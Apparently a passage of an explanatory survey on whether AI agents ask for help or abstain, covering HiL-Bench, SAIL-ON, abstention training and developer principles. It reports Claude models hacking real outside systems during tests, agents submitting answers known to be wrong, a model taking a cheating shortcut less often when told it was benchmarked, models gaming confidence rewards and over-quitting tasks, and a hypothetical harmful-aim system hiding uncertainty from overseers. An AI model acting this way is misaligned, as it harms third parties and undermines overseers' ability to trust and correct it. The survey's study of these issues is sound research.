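Ask-F1 gives unnecessary questions and missed gaps the same weight, but they are equally serious in few real tasks. With five gaps, an agent that asks one good question has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. One that asks 25 questions and resolves all five gaps has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%. Both have an Ask-F1 of 33%. The second agent is much better if a wrong guess could delete a customer's records, but probably worse if the gaps concern the layout of a report. Anyone who knows how serious each mistake is will therefore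 find precision and recall more useful separately.

### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, published HiL-Bench in April 2026. It has 300 tasks, half of which ask an agent to change the code of a large software project and half to write a database query. The tasks come from two older benchmarks, and the researchers chose ones that leading models could usually solve. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, which made 1,131 gaps in all:

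| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A query concerns "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | A query asks about northern California schools but names southern ones |

An agent must not be able to guess the missing information or find it in the files. For example, the annotators could not leave out the number of retries if it was three, because experienced programmers would try three anyway. The researchers also ran each task without letting the models ask questions, and kept it only if they solved it at most 5% of the time.

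Most gaps become apparent only during the work. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task and let it ask questions, but not look at the database. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore do badly.

A language model plays the human. It compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A very broad question counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps resolves only one. These rules make the scoring repeatable, but they also make the simulated human stricter than most colleagues would be. In a check against human labels, it recognized 91% of the valid questions. If its errors were independent, an agent that asked one good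 question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only 69% of the time. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but that would lower its precision somewhat.

In other ways the simulated human is easier to work with than a real one. It can answer every question and is never busy, so the test leaves out most of the problems that Waymo's cars had in the blackout.

### The first results

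The models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they were given all the information at the start, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
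| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Coding | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The GPT models mostly failed by asking too few questions. GPT-5.3 Codex asked one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6, but many were too broad. All four models found fewer gaps in the coding tasks than Claude and Gemini found in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without recognizing that they have guessed.

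Some failures came after the model had noticed a problem. The researchers examined 20 database tasks in which Claude could have asked for help but pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. The reasoning models in AbstentionBench also expressed doubt and then answered anyway. GPT-5.4 used a column in its query after reading that the column did not exist in the database.

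Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgment about when to ask, not the ability to do the work. The low recall supports this, but the drop in solved tasks makes the problem look worse than it is, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to the 39% of tasks that Claude solved. Receiving the information late may also have caused some of the drop, since Gulati and colleagues found that an answer is usually worth less once an agent has built on a wrong assumption.

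### The December leaderboard

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranked Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The margins of error are over four points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The text beside the ranking still gives an outdated best result of 24%.

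The ranking does not label its scores, but they are almost certainly the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. GPT-5.4's score of 9.67 is close to the 9% of tasks it solved in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. The top score of 79.67 also matches 239 tasks out of 300.

Some of the apparent progress since April has nothing to do with newer models, because several old ones now score higher too:

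| Model | Solved, according to the paper | December leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 41.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 9.67 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% | 4.33 |

Scale Labs does not explain the increases or mention revising the tasks, and it still describes the same 300 tasks and 1,131 gaps. A change in the tasks, the simulated human or the settings could have caused the increases. The fairest comparison is therefore within the December ranking, where the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is still a large improvement in eight months.

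Under the same rough assumptions as before, an agent that finds 80% of the gaps would solve about 80% of the tasks within three attempts, but only 41% on any single attempt, which is all a user normally gets. A score near 80 does not mean that an agent asks when it should 80% of the time. The ranking also gives each model a single score, so it does not show how many needless questions the leaders asked.

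A model that rarely guesses at facts does not necessarily rank high, either. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed on AA-Omniscience at high effort but scored only 62.00 here at medium effort. Knowing that one cannot recall a fact and noticing that an instruction is incomplete seem to be partly separate skills.

### The software around the model

All but one or two of these models ran in SWE-agent, a simple harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands). Most programmers use a more elaborate one. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested several commercial and open-source harnesses on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both have a built-in way to ask the user a question but hardly used it. Some harnesses strongly discourage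 or prevent questions once the agent has finished planning and started writing code.

The researchers then added detailed instructions on when and how to ask, along with the question tool from HiL-Bench. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex improved most when told that it must ask or it would fail, which raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. Claude Code responded less to such demands, but it improved by about a fifth when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it believed the code contained the answer.

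The score therefore measures a model and its harness together, so a company that deploys an agent has to test the combination it will use. But these gains may not carry over to ordinary work. Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps that an agent cannot fill by itself, so telling it to always ask is unlikely to do harm. Given complete instructions, the same agent might bother its user with questions it could answer from the code. A fairer test would include tasks with no gaps, where the agent should ask nothing.

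### Gaps in the instructions and gaps in the model

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent notices that it lacks a fact in familiar kinds of work. An agent that reads "quick pit stops" can already represent every possible threshold and only needs someone to choose one. The software in Tempe, by contrast, had no way to represent a pedestrian crossing where the woman did. An agent could score 100% on HiL-Bench and still fail to notice a situation that none of its hypotheses describes.

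To test for that, somebody has to put the system in a situation its designers did not prepare it for. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced a program with this aim called SAIL-ON, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), the program ran until 2023, with ten teams building agents and six building tests. In earlier research, the same people had often designed both the agent and the unexpected situations it faced. SAIL-ON kept these jobs separate and required each agent to cope with several domains, such as Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition.

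The program eventually defined eight types of novelty, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. A new object might be a board with extra columns. In a new relation, the rooks and bishops might swap starting positions. In a new interaction, a piece that captures another might also leave the board. A new goal could be to capture one piece of each type.

A trial begins with ordinary games. At some point the evaluators introduce a change without telling the agent, and the change lasts for the rest of the trial. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed. The signal counts as correct only if it comes after the change, with no false alarm before it. This is a demanding standard. If the change comes in game 50, an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game will fail 39% of its trials before the change happens.

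The evaluators measure adaptation separately, by comparing the agent with an ordinary player that doesn't try to handle novelty. Suppose the ordinary player wins 75% of its games before the change and 40% afterwards, while the agent wins 60% afterwards. The agent's reaction score is its win rate after the change divided by the ordinary player's win rate before it, which is 60/75, or 0.8. The agent's share of the two players' combined performance after the change is 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6. A share above 0.5 means the agent did better than the ordinary player.

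### What the hidden changes revealed

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report results for a Monopoly agent that led most of the measures in one evaluation. Each trial had 100 games against three simpler players. The agent won 76% of its games before any change. The evaluators graded the changes as easy, medium or hard:

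| What changed | Trials with correct detection (easy, medium, hard) | Games won afterwards (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Values, such as rents and mortgage rates | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Classes of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Positions and color groups of properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The agent kept expected values for things like rents and dice, and compared them with what it observed. It was best at detecting changes in values. It missed more than half of the new classes of object or action, for which its designers had less reason to give it an expectation, but the best rival team detected no more than 24% of these new classes.

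Accurate detection and success often did not go together. The agent correctly detected only 32% of the hard changes to positions and colors, yet it won 82% of the games that followed, more than before. It detected 48% of the hard new classes but won only 29% of the games. Holder and colleagues likewise concluded from the whole program that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents kept performing well because their strategy did not rely on what had changed. Identifying the kind of change did not help much either.

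Noticing a change seems to matter more for people. *NovPhy* (2023) applied the SAIL-ON method to physical puzzles, testing eight novelties in each of five kinds of situation. Human players scored above 80% in most of the 40 combinations. In some combinations, players who took longer to notice the change adapted less well.

These results make detection look less important than it would be outside a game. An agent that plays well without noticing a new rule loses nothing. Noticing could have prompted an agent that was playing badly to ask for help, but the Monopoly trials gave it nobody to ask, and its detection signal went only to the evaluators. HiL-Bench supplies a helper but doesn't give the agent anything of an unfamiliar kind. A test of whether a system asks when its model fails would need a hidden change, a helper who understands that change, and a penalty for needless questions.

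### Novelties that somebody thought of

SAIL-ON hid the changes from the agents' designers, but the evaluators still had to think of them and write them into a simulator, which favors changes that are easy to simulate. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) also reports that the evaluators periodically released a few novelties from past tests to help the teams improve. That is reasonable in a research program, but designers gradually learn from it what sort of surprise to expect.

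If a system handles 300 randomly chosen novelties from one source without a failure, its failure rate on that source is probably below 1%, but its failure rate on another source could be higher. Testing more novelties from the first source does not solve this. Holder and colleagues also found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a novelty will be, so a tester cannot simply include harder ones and assume that those the system meets in use will be easier.

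Developers sometimes have to see a failure before they can write a test for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models' surroundings therefore contradicted their instructions, and stopping to report this would have prevented the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution, which should catch a repeat of the failure.

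### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often remark during a task that it looks like a test, and guess at its purpose. Testers can look for such remarks in a model's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

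Merely suspecting that it is being tested need not change how a model behaves. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In both, an agent on a long task ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, which is often the moment to stop or ask. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

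Other evidence points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. It may not conflict with the OpenAI result, because the added line revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

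Developers seldom publish the size of this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, so readers cannot correct for the effect.

HiL-Bench could be affected too, because its instructions nearly state the purpose of the test by telling the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when stuck. Agents may therefore ask more readily there than in ordinary use. The very low scores of Codex and Claude Code with their default settings fit this explanation, but those harnesses discourage questions, which could also explain the scores.

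One way around the problem is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI takes conversations from a recent model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them from partway through. This gives the new model fewer reasons to suspect a test than an invented scenario would. But the method can only replay situations that have already occurred, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to something new.

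## Training a system to ask

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a main reason models keep making up facts is that developers optimize them to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

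Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If the score counts only correct answers, the model gets 60 by admitting what it doesn't know and about 70 by guessing, although guessing also adds about 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, a model whose chance of being right is b expects b − (1 − b)λ from answering. This is above zero when

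b > λ / (1 + λ)

which is Chow's rule in another form. To set the threshold at t, the tester makes the penalty t/(1 − t):

| Penalty | Threshold | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

In the example with 100 questions, a penalty of 1 would cut the guessing model's score to 40 and leave the other at 60.

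### Stating the rule is not enough

A model may not follow a scoring rule stated in its prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that these models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

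Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, the threshold barely affected whether they abstained. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing its chance of error.

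### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can directly change a model's incentive to guess. In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know", this reward favors the second. A reward that counts both as failures favors neither, and it discourages abstaining if a third answer happens to be right.

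The table shows results for a small Llama model that could consult retrieved documents while answering factual questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | 57% | 19% | 24% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-level reward gave up about four points of accuracy and halved the wrong answers.

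But a model trained this way can stop answering altogether. *KARL* (2026) reports that with the same fixed rewards, a model may abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens. Suppose the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average. Training on the hard questions makes the model answer less often, and it answers fewer easy ones too because the same weights control its response to every question. Once it hardly ever answers, there are hardly any right answers to reward. The collapse looks like progress because the average reward rises from below zero toward zero.

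Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse did not occur when they removed the rewards from the hard questions. A larger model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* may have avoided the problem because its training questions were easier for its models.

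Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw a similar collapse in a maze where an agent could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square nearby. The goal was worth 1 and an error 0. When the safe square was worth 0.3 or more, an agent trained by a standard method soon retreated every time. At 0.1, it almost stopped retreating. Their remedy is to maximize

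(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the agent should be. The logarithm makes rare successes count. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% improves the first term as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so training still pushes toward success after the agent has almost stopped trying.

On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that the model declined more than 70% of the problems. That is a good result if wrong answers do harm, but it leaves most of the problems for someone else to solve.

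### Rewarding honest confidence

Che and colleagues recommend a different solution, which is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a threshold applied later decides which answers to use. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward suited to this:

reward = y − (y − q)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the reported confidence. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A model whose chance of being right is b does best by honestly reporting b. Its expected reward is then b², so it also gains by being right more often.

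The first y in the formula is needed because, if the reward were 1 − (y − q)², a model could earn the maximum by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes small models that exploited confidence rewards in this way, mostly by abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer in the experiment.

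When Che and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model to report confidence, and also rewarded right answers, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The share of questions it answered with the threshold applied rose from 47% to about 80%. However, Arora and colleagues found that their own method solved more problems with fewer errors than a threshold combined with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, so neither approach is clearly better.

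An outside threshold also depends on confidence estimates that remain accurate on new questions. Moon calibrated such a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At 75%, the threshold did worse than simply telling the model to answer or abstain.

### One model for different stakes

The right threshold depends on the task, since a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film title. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt. Earlier researchers had tried this, but their model ignored the target.

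He and colleagues blame a common step in training, which subtracts the average reward in each group of answers and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9. This step turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the model cannot learn that one mistake is worse than the other. He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable.

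When the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Moon's own attempt to train a model on stated thresholds was less successful. That model did not consistently follow thresholds missing from its training, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt.

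### Rewarding useful questions

Asking a good question lets a model continue a task that it would otherwise end by saying "I don't know." Trinh and colleagues used the incomplete tasks in HiL-Bench to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask such questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found. The researchers did not use Ask-F1 itself as the reward because a single score at the end gives little information about which questions helped.

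For a task with four gaps, the rewards work out as follows:

| What the model does | From questions | From coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks 5 questions and finds 3 gaps | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| Asks 4 questions and finds 4 gaps | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Asks 40 questions and finds 4 gaps | −2.4 | 1 | −1.4 |

Finding one more gap in this task is worth 0.55 (0.3 + 0.25), so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. That threshold is low, and a busy person might want a higher one. Increasing the penalty for a useless question to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 48%.

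Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, trained separate copies of the model on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 other tasks of each kind. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The models also solved more tasks, although training did not reward correct solutions. Training on one kind of task also improved questions on the other kind, but by less.

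Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, a skill not tied to databases or code. The transfer is encouraging, but both kinds of task used the same simulated human, and every task had at least three gaps. The model could instead have learned that something is always missing, or how to phrase a question so that the simulated human accepts it.

### Permission to quit

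Changing an agent's instructions takes fewer resources than training it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks in which a language model simulated tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. Each request left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

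The researchers tested the standard instructions alone and with each of two additions. The first told the agent it could quit at any time. The second required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it could safely get that information itself. In the Bitcoin example, an agent with the first addition noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. With the second, it stopped and asked which address to use.

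A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The first addition raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The second raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The averages conceal large differences among models, as these results for the second addition show:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
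| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

Claude could quit 72% of its tasks and remain almost as helpful because its helpfulness was low to begin with, and a careless attempt at a risky task is not much help. The safety score also favors quitting, because an agent that takes no risky action gets full marks. Since the researchers chose only risky tasks, the experiment does not show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

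Plaut, who supervised the study, acknowledges another gap in it in his research agenda. The second addition told agents to be careful as well as to quit, and no group received a safety instruction without the option of quitting, so some or all of the improvement could have come from the emphasis on safety. The instructions may still be worth adding when deploying an agent, but the experiment cannot show that permission to quit helped.

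### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish general principles for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It encourages Claude to find a way to ask while continuing to work, or to make choices that people can reverse. It also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

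Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model in a live conversation should usually make a first attempt, state its assumptions and then check them with the user, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. If no person is there to reply, as when another program reads the output, the model should generally not ask clarifying questions.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to fail the task if the alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

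Anthropic and OpenAI thus ask their models to weigh the burden of an interruption against the harm of a mistake, much as the decision rules do. Microsoft's priority leaves less to the model's judgment, which should make violations easier to identify. But a model can apply any of these principles only after it detects a reason to hesitate.

### Whether the lesson carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation in which it should ask, so the training has to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether alignment training carries over in this way. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models themselves acted in fictional dilemmas. The training cut misbehavior on this test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents about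 Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not performance on separate audits.

This suggests that a model may learn more about when to ask from explanations of why a person's answer matters than from practice on one benchmark. But behaving well in an ethical dilemma is a different skill from noticing missing information. The HiL-Bench training, which included no explanations, also carried over between databases and software. A direct test would train one model on explanations and another on practice, then compare how they respond to a kind of situation neither has seen.

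### A system with bad aims

A system with harmful aims would have a reason not to ask for help, since a question could alert the person who would stop it. Plaut accepts that such a system would probably hide its uncertainty. But he intends asking for help to be part of the training that gives a system its aims, not a way to catch a system that already has bad ones. He proposes making the system uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask.

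Suppose the coffee robot is about to knock over the vase. It estimates a 10% chance that its owner cares about the vase, in which case the loss would be 20. Asking has a loss of 1. Going ahead has an expected loss of 2, so the robot should ask. If it were certain that the vase didn't matter, it would estimate no loss from going ahead and would never ask, even if it was wrong.

Plaut's reply sets a reasonable limit on the method's purpose, but it depends on the system staying uncertain about its objective. A system can become confident in a wrong objective, as it can in any other wrong hypothesis, and would then lose this reason to ask. A system with other aims could also learn to ask during training because asking earns rewards, then stop once it is in use. Developers therefore need safeguards that work without the system's cooperation, such as limits on what it can do and independent monitoring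 of its actions.
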